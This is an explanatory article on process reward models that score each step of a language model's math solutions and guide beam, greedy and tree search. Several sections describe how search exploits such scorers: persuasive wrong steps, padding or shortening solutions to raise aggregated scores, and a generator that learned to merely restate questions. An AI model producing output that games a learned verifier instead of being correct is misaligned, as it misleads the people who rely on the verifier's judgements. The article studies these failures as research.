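# Process reward models as guides for step-by-step search, and how search exploits them

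## What a step-by-step scorer is and why search needs one

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learned model that scores each step of a solution as a language model writes it, estimating how well the reasoning is going so far. Programs use these scores to pick one of several finished solutions or, in a form of search, to decide which unfinished solutions to continue.

Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and on mathematics problems they do much better when they write out their working. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school word problems with written steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. But each step builds on the ones before it, and Cobbe and colleagues also noted that a solution which veers off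 course soon becomes unrecoverable. (Models that developers have since trained to reason at length do catch some of their own slips.)

The model that proposes the steps is the *generator*. A *partial solution* is the problem together with the steps written so far. A *verifier* is any learned model that scores solutions or parts of them. The simplest way to combine a generator with a verifier is *best-of-N*, which samples N complete solutions independently, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

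Best-of-N wastes many steps by continuing solutions after a mistake. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the generator gets each step right with probability 0.8 and never repairs a wrong one. Only about 11% of complete solutions are right (0.8 to the tenth power), and an average sample has five and a half steps after its first mistake. Now suppose a program generates two candidates for each step, uses a perfect scorer to pick a right one, and continues only from there. At least one of the two is right 96% of the time, so the finished solution is right about 66% of the time. This takes twenty steps, the same number as generating two complete solutions, which would include a right one only 20% of the time.

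Chess programs have long used scores to guide their search because they cannot play every line out to checkmate. They look some moves ahead, score each position they reach, and spend their time on the lines with good scores. A score for a partial solution guides search in the same way. But while the rules of chess determine who won, a program working on a new mathematics problem has no such rules to determine whether its final answer is correct, and the verifier that guided the search often chooses that answer too.

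An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a verifier that learns only from whether final answers are right, and it normally scores finished solutions. A PRM instead scores each step, and it usually learns from step labels provided by people or automatic procedures.

### Two candidate first steps

Take a small problem. A van drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h; what is its average speed for the whole trip? The generator proposes two first steps, and a PRM scores them (the scores are invented):

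- Step A, score 0.86: "Both legs are the same length, so the average speed is the average of 30 and 60."
- Step B, score 0.71: "The outward leg takes 60 / 30 = 2 hours."

A scorer could rate step A higher because it opens with a true remark and gets most of the way to an answer, while step B is one line of routine arithmetic. A search that keeps only the best-scored candidate continues from A, and the generator reaches the wrong answer, 45 km/h. From B, it would have found that the return leg takes one hour, so the van covers 120 km in three hours and its average speed is 40 km/h, the correct answer.

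Best-of-N could also fail on this problem if the verifier gave the finished 45 km/h solution the top score. But the N samples might still include the correct solution, which a majority vote or a better verifier could find, whereas the step-by-step search never generated it.

In the ten-step example, the success rate depends heavily on the scorer. If the scorer picks at random whenever one candidate is right and the other wrong, the rate drops from 66% to 11%, which a single sample achieves with half the compute. If it prefers the wrong candidate in 70% of such pairs, the rate falls to about 5%, which is worse than not searching.

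### From checking answers to checking steps

Trained verifiers for written mathematics go back to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who also released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a generator, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier on the marks. At test time they ran best-of-N with N = 100. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain they equated to making the model 30 times larger. Their verifier gave a score after every token, so it could have scored unfinished solutions, but they used it to rank finished ones.

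"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator. It suggested that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Such heuristics are fine for ranking ordinary samples, but they are a concern when search optimizes against them, because it may find wrong solutions that score well.

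*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested on GSM8K whether labels on steps beat labels on answers. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in 1,560 model-written solutions. For each test problem, the researchers sampled 96 solutions and chose an answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. The final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, compared with 22.3% for a plain majority vote, so both verifiers helped a good deal but differed little. The rate of right answers reached through at least one wrong step was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but disagreement among the raters makes the uncertainty on both figures larger than the gap.

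In early experiments for that study, Uesato and colleagues tried choosing among candidates after each generated step instead of ranking full solutions, and final-answer error rose by 1–2%. They report this in a single sentence, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a verifier that ranks finished solutions well may not be good at choosing between partial ones.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the case for step labels much stronger in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They moved to a harder test set, MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in five levels of difficulty, with answers that a program can grade by exact match. They hired people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released the result as PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions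 to 12,000 problems. Most of the labelling effort went to "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong, so the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. To get enough training problems, they used 4,500 from MATH's test split and kept the remaining 500, which later papers call MATH-500, for evaluation.

Their generator, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The PRM multiplied the step scores in each solution to estimate the probability that every step was right. In the ICLR version of the paper (Lightman et al., 2024), the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for the majority vote. The PRM's lead widened as N grew. In one trigonometry problem, only about one sample in a thousand was correct, and the PRM gave its highest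 score to a correct one.

The three figures do not come from a controlled comparison, as Lightman and colleagues pointed out. They had trained the ORM on a different and much larger set of solutions, which were not selected for convincing errors. So they ran a smaller comparison in which they trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The verifier trained on step labels did better at every data size. This is decent evidence that step labels provide more information per solution, at least when a good PRM supplies them.

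This result is weaker evidence about search, because all of these comparisons used best-of-N, where the PRM never influenced what the generator wrote next. The result also didn't carry over easily to other generators. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a PRM on PRM800K for use with Google's PaLM 2 models and found it easy to exploit "via even naïve strategies such as best-of-N sampling". They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K looked too different from PaLM 2's.

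Many later experiments also report results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) describes as an answer-based qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the score of a method that solves half of them has a standard error of about 9 points. Small differences on AIME therefore mean little. On MATH-500, the standard error is just under 2 points at the accuracy of Lightman and colleagues' PRM.

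PRMs are still in use, and their scores now guide more of what the generator writes. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a PRM scores each partial solution within a finished attempt, and the generator rewrites everything from the lowest-scored step onward. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends PRM-guided tree search from mathematics to tasks where a model must look up documents between steps, and uses the search to produce training data.

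### What the search maximizes

These procedures all keep the candidates that the verifier scores highest, without checking whether they are correct. This works as long as high scores go to correct steps. If an incorrect step scores higher than the correct ones, the search keeps it, and the more candidates the search examines, the more likely it is to find such a step.

An *exploit* is a feature of a solution that raises the verifier's score without making the solution more correct. Exploits can arise without anyone designing them. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each hold a bag of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to Alice's, and the problem asks how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator's solution counted five ways to return the same colour, one per colour, out of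 30 possible outcomes, and gave 1/6. But after the first move Bob has two balls of the matching colour, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The PRM failed to detect the error. "Five colours, so five ways" sounds like a correct counting argument, and a search that rewards arguments for sounding correct will find more errors of this kind.

*Over-optimization* means pushing a proxy score so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021, when their best-of-N accuracy rose until N reached 400 and then declined. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. Lightman and colleagues found that their ORM's accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems fell slightly as N grew, while the PRM's did not.

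The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the true goal, trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, and optimized against the proxies. The true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

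$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the generator's ordinary output. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and for best-of-N that divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so it depends on N alone. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage, and the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000.

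They also separated two causes of the gap between proxy score and true quality. If a proxy is the truth plus well-behaved random noise, the selected response is worse than its score suggests, but more selection never lowers true quality. They attributed actual declines mostly to selection pushing responses outside the range the proxy had learned from, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer in its training data.

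More training data delays over-optimization, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model, and confirms in experiments, that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. Since K grows as log N in best-of-N, the largest useful N grows at most roughly in proportion to M.

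These laws describe scores for whole responses. Gao and colleagues listed beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends them together, among the forms of optimization they had not tried. A search that uses its scorer at every step will probably find the scorer's errors sooner than one that uses it once at the end, but their curves can't show whether this is true.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have reason to care about PRM-guided search beyond its mathematics scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A generator combined with a search fits that definition, with the verifier as its objective. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision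 is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But the search rewards a learned prediction of that endorsement, which is why *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts PRMs as gameable, unlike checks that a program can carry out exactly. In most AI systems, the objective, if there is one, is hidden in the weights, but with PRM-guided search on problems with known answers, a researcher can read the objective directly, increase the optimization by widening the search, and count how often the top-scored solution is wrong.

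## Deciding what a step's score means and training the scorer

Anyone who trains a PRM has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, what the score should estimate, where the training labels come from, and how to combine step scores into one score for a solution. Each decision affects which errors a search can exploit.

### Where a step ends

Most projects use line breaks to separate steps. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to write one step per line, and Snell and colleagues split solutions at every newline. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits them at blank lines. The PRM reads the problem and the solution so far, and gives a score after the last token of each step.

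This takes little effort, but the generator's layout then determines what gets a score. The same calculation can take one line or three, and a weak inference can share a paragraph with two sound ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the alternatives, including scoring every token, merging neighbouring steps, and placing boundaries according to a model's confidence.

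### Correctness, value and progress

Write $q$ for the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_t$ for the steps so far. A score can estimate the *correctness* of the latest step:

$$c_t = P(s_t \text{ is correct} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

It can estimate the *value* of the partial solution, which is the chance that a right answer will follow:

$$V_t = P(\text{the final answer is right} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

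Or it can estimate *progress*, the amount by which the latest step changed that chance (researchers in reinforcement learning call this the advantage):

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Value and progress both depend on which model finishes the solution, so they have no meaning until someone names that model.

Suppose a generator solves the van problem from the previous section half the time. After the sound step "The outward leg takes 60 / 30 = 2 hours", it succeeds 80% of the time, and after the faulty step that averages the two speeds, it succeeds 20% of the time. The sound step has correctness near 1, value 0.8 and progress +0.3. The faulty step has correctness near 0, value 0.2 and progress −0.3. A third candidate step, "The van uses the same road both ways", is true, so its correctness is also near 1. But it brings the generator no closer to the answer, so its value is 0.5 and its progress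 is 0.

A search that ranks candidates by correctness can't distinguish this useless step from the sound one. Lightman and colleagues had annotators label a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable but did not advance the solution, and their PRM's final scoring rule treated neutral as positive. In best-of-N, treating neutral as negative instead changed accuracy by less than a point. The choice can do more harm in a step-by-step search, which can pick a neutral step every time.

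Something like this happened while Lightman and colleagues were collecting the first 5% of their labels. Annotators rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps". Because people made those judgements, even a scorer that reproduced human correctness labels perfectly could stall a search in the same way.

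Labelling a step's usefulness separately from its correctness is hard. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) has an "OK" class for correct steps that add little. But when *PRO-Step* used frontier models to check its automatic labels, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 0.12 figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the check.

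A different weakness of value scores is that they can give a wrong step a good score if the generator usually recovers from it. Progress scores give the useless step zero, but they also reward recoveries. If the generator averages the two speeds and then corrects the mistake, returning to where it was before, the correction scores +0.3, as much as the sound first step. A search that ranked steps by progress alone might therefore favor solutions with mistakes to correct.

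Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, compared a correctness scorer with a value scorer on a benchmark for detecting wrong steps. The correctness scorer did better on early steps and the value scorer on later ones, which makes sense because the outcome is hard to predict when most of the solution is unwritten. They then trained one model to produce both scores and added them, with a weight on the value score. In a step-by-step search on MATH-500 with 100 samples, the combination beat the correctness scorer by 3.8 points, a useful gain but not a large one on 500 problems.

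### Labels from people and from rollouts

Human marking is the most direct source of correctness labels, but it is slow. Annotators for the main part of PRM800K first had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They could see the right final answer but no reference solution, and they stopped marking each solution at the first wrong step. The PRM is therefore not trained on steps that follow a mistake, although it constantly has to score such steps during search.

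Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with *rollouts*. A rollout is a continuation of a partial solution to its end, sampled to see how it turns out. To label a step, a language model writes $N$ rollouts from it and a program compares their answers with the known one. There are two ways to turn the result into a label:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{rollouts with the right answer}}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

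The soft label estimates the value, while the hard label is meant to indicate whether the partial solution is *viable*, meaning that a correct answer can still be reached from it.

Suppose that eight rollouts start from the faulty step in the van problem. Five end with the answer 45 km/h. The other three work out the total time anyway and get the right answer, 40 km/h. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label trains the PRM to score averaging the two speeds as a good step. The soft label is also imprecise with only eight rollouts, with a standard error of about 0.17.

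In training, the PRM's score $r$ for a step incurs the cross-entropy loss

$$-\,[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,]$$

which is lowest when $r = y$. A soft label of 0.375 pulls the score towards 0.375, and a hard label pulls it all the way to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels from eight rollouts per step and found that soft labels made no substantial difference. Snell and colleagues used soft labels from 16. At eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs about 80 continuations. *SCAN* (2025) names this cost and the noise in the labels as the two main problems with the method.

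More rollouts make a soft label more accurate, but they can make a hard label less accurate. Suppose the model recovers from a wrong step in one rollout out of ten, on average. The hard rule labels that step good 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. When Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own annotations of 160 steps from GSM8K, 86% were right with four rollouts, and accuracy fell as they added more, which they attributed to false positives.

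Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the model finishes a problem correctly only one time in twenty, even after a good step, eight rollouts will all fail 66% of the time, and the step will get a 0.

Even so, the method worked. Wang and colleagues used their PRM to choose the best of 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This solved 44.5% of MATH-500, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. With a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the PRM's lead over both was less than two points, which is within the noise. They also used the PRM as the reward for training the smaller Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with an ORM as the reward.

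### A value belongs to one generator

A rollout label measures what one model can do from a given point, so it may be wrong for any other model. It tends to be too low for a stronger generator, which can finish partial solutions that the first model could not, and too high for a weaker one.

The Mistral experiment gives some evidence of this. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among Mistral's solutions with the PRM solved 37.3% of MATH-500, against 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, choosing with the same PRM solved 41.1%, slightly less than the vote's 42.3%. Wang and colleagues thought the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved model. Training against the PRM may also have taught Mistral to write wrong solutions that the PRM scores highly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Snell and colleagues saw a similar loss without training against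 the PRM. Their PRM, trained using rollouts from a PaLM 2 model, was less effective on solutions from a version of that model fine-tuned to revise its own answers.

A scorer trained on human labels may do poorly on a new generator's solutions, even though a step's correctness, unlike its rollout score, doesn't depend on which model continues it. Snell and colleagues turned to rollouts because their PRM800K-trained scorer was so easy to exploit, which they suspected was due to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's. Wang and colleagues, whose PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K, gave the same explanation and added that their own dataset was four times larger. Neither group tested this explanation by collecting human labels on its own generator's solutions, so it remains plausible but unproven. If it is right, the scorer must have learned the style of GPT-4's correct steps as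 well as their correctness, and unfamiliar phrasing would be enough to mislead it.

### Checking rollout labels with a judge

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, also started with rollout labels and were disappointed with the results. They then compared these labels with human labels and with labels from a judge, a large language model prompted to check each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels and tested each PRM in two ways. Best-of-8 scores only the final answer of the solution the PRM chooses. In ProcessBench, the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

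| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, data of Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, and it used the least data. The order of the last three rows reverses in best-of-8, although the differences are small and a majority vote (66.2%) beat all four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to generators often reaching right answers through faulty reasoning. A PRM that correctly marks such solutions down scores lower in best-of-8 as a result.

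The details fit the two errors described above. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions, presumably because the rollouts had failed after many good steps. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. Repaired mistakes did at least as much damage. Zhang and colleagues took 259 solutions that reached the right answer after a wrong step, all from the hardest part of ProcessBench. A PRM trained on the data of Wang and colleagues located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for one trained on PRM800K.

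Their remedy was to keep a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and training on it gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on the judge's labels for the full set. After filtering, hard labels also clearly beat soft ones. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, located 56% of the errors in those 259 solutions, and reached 67.6% in best-of-8, finally ahead of the majority vote. The filter can't fully explain the jump to 73.5, since training on filtered data had at first only matched training on the judge's labels. The final training data was also filtered from a much larger pool.

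Some errors pass both checks. If a wrong step reads well enough that the judge accepts it, and the rollouts tend to recover from it, both sources label the step correct and the PRM learns to approve it. These persuasive errors are the most important ones for the scorer to catch during search.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds correct and erroneous chains of formal inferences for training. Each step lists its supporting facts and the rule it applies, so its validity is known when the chain is made, and no model has to judge it. The labels are exact, but they measure only correctness, so a valid step that makes no progress still gets the top score.

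### Measuring progress with a second model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a score for search shouldn't measure correctness at all, because a generator may need trivial or even wrong steps on its way to the answer. They also think value alone is a poor guide when the search can keep only a few partial solutions. The conference version, by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), has an example with two partial solutions of value 0.60 and 0.30, and three candidate next steps for each:

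| Continuing from | Values after each candidate step | Progress of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Value 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
| Value 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

A search that keeps the two steps with the highest values keeps those at 0.70 and 0.55. Both continue the first partial solution, and the 0.55 step made it worse. If the search instead ranks steps by value plus progress, weighted equally, it keeps the steps valued at 0.70 and 0.50, one from each partial solution. Judged alone, the 0.55 step is still a better choice than the 0.50 step. But the two continuations of the first solution share the same earlier steps, so a hidden flaw there would ruin both.

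Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second model, which they call the *prover*. They score a step as $V + \alpha A'$, where $V$ is the value under the generator, $A'$ is progress under the prover and $\alpha$ is a weight. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it fails from every point in a solution, or succeeds from every point, progress is close to zero for every step.

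They prefer to use the generator itself as the prover, giving it several attempts. If the generator succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a good step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2. With one attempt, the step scores 0.10. With four attempts, the probability of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step scores 0.25. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the step scores only 0.03. In their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For their 27-billion-parameter generator, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

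Search with this score was over 8% more accurate on MATH than best-of-N with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, but that comparison changes both the scorer and the search method. Comparing it with the same search guided by value alone is fairer. In that comparison, Setlur and colleagues report an eightfold gain in efficiency for a 9-billion-parameter generator.

They also trained a generator by reinforcement learning on the wrong score, value under a strong prover, and it learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem as well from a restated question as from the original, so every restatement earned nearly full marks. This happened in training, not search, but the flaw is in the score, and a search that ranked steps the same way would not favor real work over restatement. Under the same prover, the restatements would have scored zero for progress.

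Progress is a noisy score because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. When the true value is about 0.5 and each estimate comes from eight rollouts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, as large as the progress that most steps make. A step can also help the prover without helping the generator, for example by setting up a method that only the prover can carry out. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* therefore requires that the two models not disagree too much about which steps are good.

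*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a simpler version outside mathematics. It trains a PRM to help write software tests, and labels most steps by comparing each step's rollout score with the previous step's. A manual check of 450 of these labels led to 46 corrections, about one in ten.

### Turning step scores into one score

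*Aggregation* is the rule that turns many step scores into one score for a solution. The common rules take the last score, the minimum, the mean, the sum or the product. Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the generator then adds three trivial steps, such as restating the answer, which score 0.98 each:

| Rule | Three steps | With three trivial steps added | Effect of padding |
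|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.60 | 0.98 | Raises the score |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.87 | Raises the score |
| Sum | 2.30 | 5.24 | Raises the score |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.41 | Lowers the score |

Summing the step scores rewards any extra step with a positive score. Averaging them rewards extra steps that score above the current average, and using only the last score rewards a good final line whatever came before it. Multiplying them favours shorter solutions. Three trivial steps barely lower the product, but thirty sound steps at 0.98 each give 0.55, while ten give 0.82, so a solution can score higher by leaving out work. Lightman and colleagues, who used the product, noted this slight bias against longer solutions.

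The minimum favours neither padding nor brevity in this example. When scores are noisy, it slightly favours short solutions, because each extra step is another chance of an undeservedly low score. It also depends only on the worst step, so a solution with one doubtful step ties with a solution that has five equally doubtful ones. If steps are paragraphs, a generator can sometimes raise the minimum by putting the doubtful inference in a paragraph of sound ones.

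How much damage a rule does depends on what the scores mean. The trivial steps got 0.98 because the example uses correctness scores. An exact value scorer would give each of them 0.6, because restating the answer doesn't make it more likely to be right, so adding these steps wouldn't change the last score. Exact progress scores would be 0 for each trivial step. Even the sum would then be safe, because it would always equal the final value minus the starting value, regardless of the number of steps.

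This is why Zhang and colleagues recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Multiplying values makes little sense, because a solution valued at 0.5 at each of three steps would score 0.125. Snell and colleagues also chose the last score for their rollout-trained PRM. But a PRM only approximates the value it was trained to predict. If it scores a confident restatement of the answer above the reasoning that led there, the last-score rule passes the whole error on to the search.

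## Running the search: beam, lookahead and tree methods

Search methods guided by a PRM differ in how many partial solutions they keep, how far they look ahead before choosing among them, and whether they can return to one they passed over.

### Step-level beam search

*Step-level beam search* extends several partial solutions by one step at a time and keeps only the highest-scored. Snell and colleagues ran it with N candidates per round and M continuations of each survivor:

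1. Sample N first steps from the generator.
2. Score each candidate with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps for each survivor, which gives N candidates again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit on rounds (40 in their case).
6. Choose an answer from the N finished solutions.

Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that best-of-N is one extreme of this procedure. With M = 1, the search discards nothing and continues every candidate once, which amounts to sampling N independent solutions. The other extreme is *greedy search*, where M = N and the search keeps a single partial solution each round.

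With N = 16, M = 4 and a problem that needs ten steps, the generator writes 16 candidate steps in each round and the PRM scores all of them. Ten rounds therefore produce 160 steps and 160 scores. The search keeps four candidates after each of the first nine rounds. After the tenth, all 16 solutions are finished and go to the final choice.

Best-of-16 also writes 160 steps, but its verifier runs only 16 times, once on each finished solution. The difference in scoring work is smaller than ten to one if the PRM can reuse its earlier computations. If the PRM has to reread each partial solution from the start, it reads 880 steps in the beam search and 160 in best-of-16.

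Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, count the budget differently. Their sample size is the number of beams kept after each round, and they generate eight candidate next steps for each beam. Beam search with a sample size of 32 therefore generates 256 steps per round, eight times as many as 32 ordinary samples would.

### How one early step takes over

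The 16 finished solutions in the example all extend one of four partial solutions of nine steps each. Those four usually have a common ancestor, so the 16 are far from separate attempts.

Suppose the first round keeps steps A, B, C and D, and the search generates four continuations of each. If the four continuations of A score highest, the search keeps them and drops everything that began with B, C or D. After two rounds, every final answer is therefore bound to start with A. If A is the step in the van problem that averages the two speeds, all 16 solutions start from the same mistake.

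This can happen without any bias in the scorer. If the scores were pure noise, each cut would keep a random four of the 16 candidates, and all 16 finished solutions would still share one first step about 70% of the time. Some first steps lose all their descendants by chance, and the search cannot bring them back. A scorer that overrates something in A speeds this up, because every continuation of A contains A.

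Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ETS*, found that beam search narrowed to a few lines of reasoning even with a very wide beam. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) measured this loss of diversity in diffusion language models, which refine a whole draft in stages instead of writing from left to right. With eight solutions per problem, PRM-guided search produced 1.75 different answers on average, compared with 4.31 for independent sampling. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 67% of problems with guided search and 81% with independent sampling.

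The same work replayed stored runs to measure how often pruning would have lost the correct solutions. Keeping only the top-scored candidate at the first stored stage would have removed every path to a correct answer in 46% of cases. At the last stage the figure was 20%, or 6% if the search kept four candidates. An early diffusion draft is harder to judge than a written first step, so these percentages may be too high for ordinary language models, but pruning later and keeping more candidates should still help.

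### Separate subtrees and softer cuts

Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush published the best-known remedy in December 2024, in *Scaling test-time compute with open models* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Snell and colleagues had used closed models and released no code, so the three set out to reproduce those results with small open models.

The main generator was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, which solves about 31% of MATH when it answers once. On MATH-500, beam search with N = 4 matched best-of-16, and with N = 16 it matched best-of-256. At N = 32 it reached the accuracy of a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a model eight times larger. The best results were close to 55%.

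The gains were uneven, however. On the easier problems beam search often did worse than best-of-N, and sometimes worse than a plain majority vote, especially with large budgets. When Beeching and colleagues inspected the search trees, they found that one highly scored step could take over the whole tree. They therefore split the search into parts that don't compete with each other, and called the result *diverse verifier tree search* (DVTS):

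1. Divide the budget of N candidates into N/M independent subtrees.
2. In each subtree, sample M first steps and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Sample M next steps from it and again keep the best.
4. Repeat step 3 until the solutions end.
5. Choose an answer from the finished solutions of all the subtrees.

With N = 16 and M = 4, this gives four greedy searches, each with four candidates per round. The generator still writes 160 steps, but the final answers descend from four separately sampled first steps, because a high score in one subtree can't remove candidates from another.

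However, DVTS can't shift its compute budget between subtrees. If only one of the four first steps is viable, beam search can use all 16 candidates to extend it, while DVTS uses three quarters of its candidates on the other three. Each subtree also keeps only one partial solution, so one bad choice can ruin the subtree.

This fits what Hugging Face reported. Beam search was better at small N, and DVTS was better at large N, where it improved results on easy and medium problems. With N = M = 4 the two methods are identical, since both keep one partial solution. The post charts this comparison but gives no accuracies, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. A 3-billion-parameter Llama also outperformed the 70-billion-parameter one when the team used whichever method worked best at each level of difficulty.

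Later experiments agree in part. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that for generators with 7 to 32 billion parameters, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems and beam search worked better on hard ones. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, best-of-N did best at every difficulty level. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama did better with more subtrees and fewer continuations in each, at the same total budget. The paper's explanation concerns formatting more than reasoning, since more varied openings led to fewer final answers in a format that the program couldn't read.

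DVTS remains a standard baseline. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) modifies it to sample fewer continuations where the candidates have nearly the same meaning.

A different way to preserve variety is to replace the cut with a sliding scale. The method REBASE, as Hooper and colleagues describe it, gives partial solution $i$ with score $R_i$ this many of the next N continuations, rounded up:

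$$W_i = N\,\frac{\exp(R_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/T)}$$

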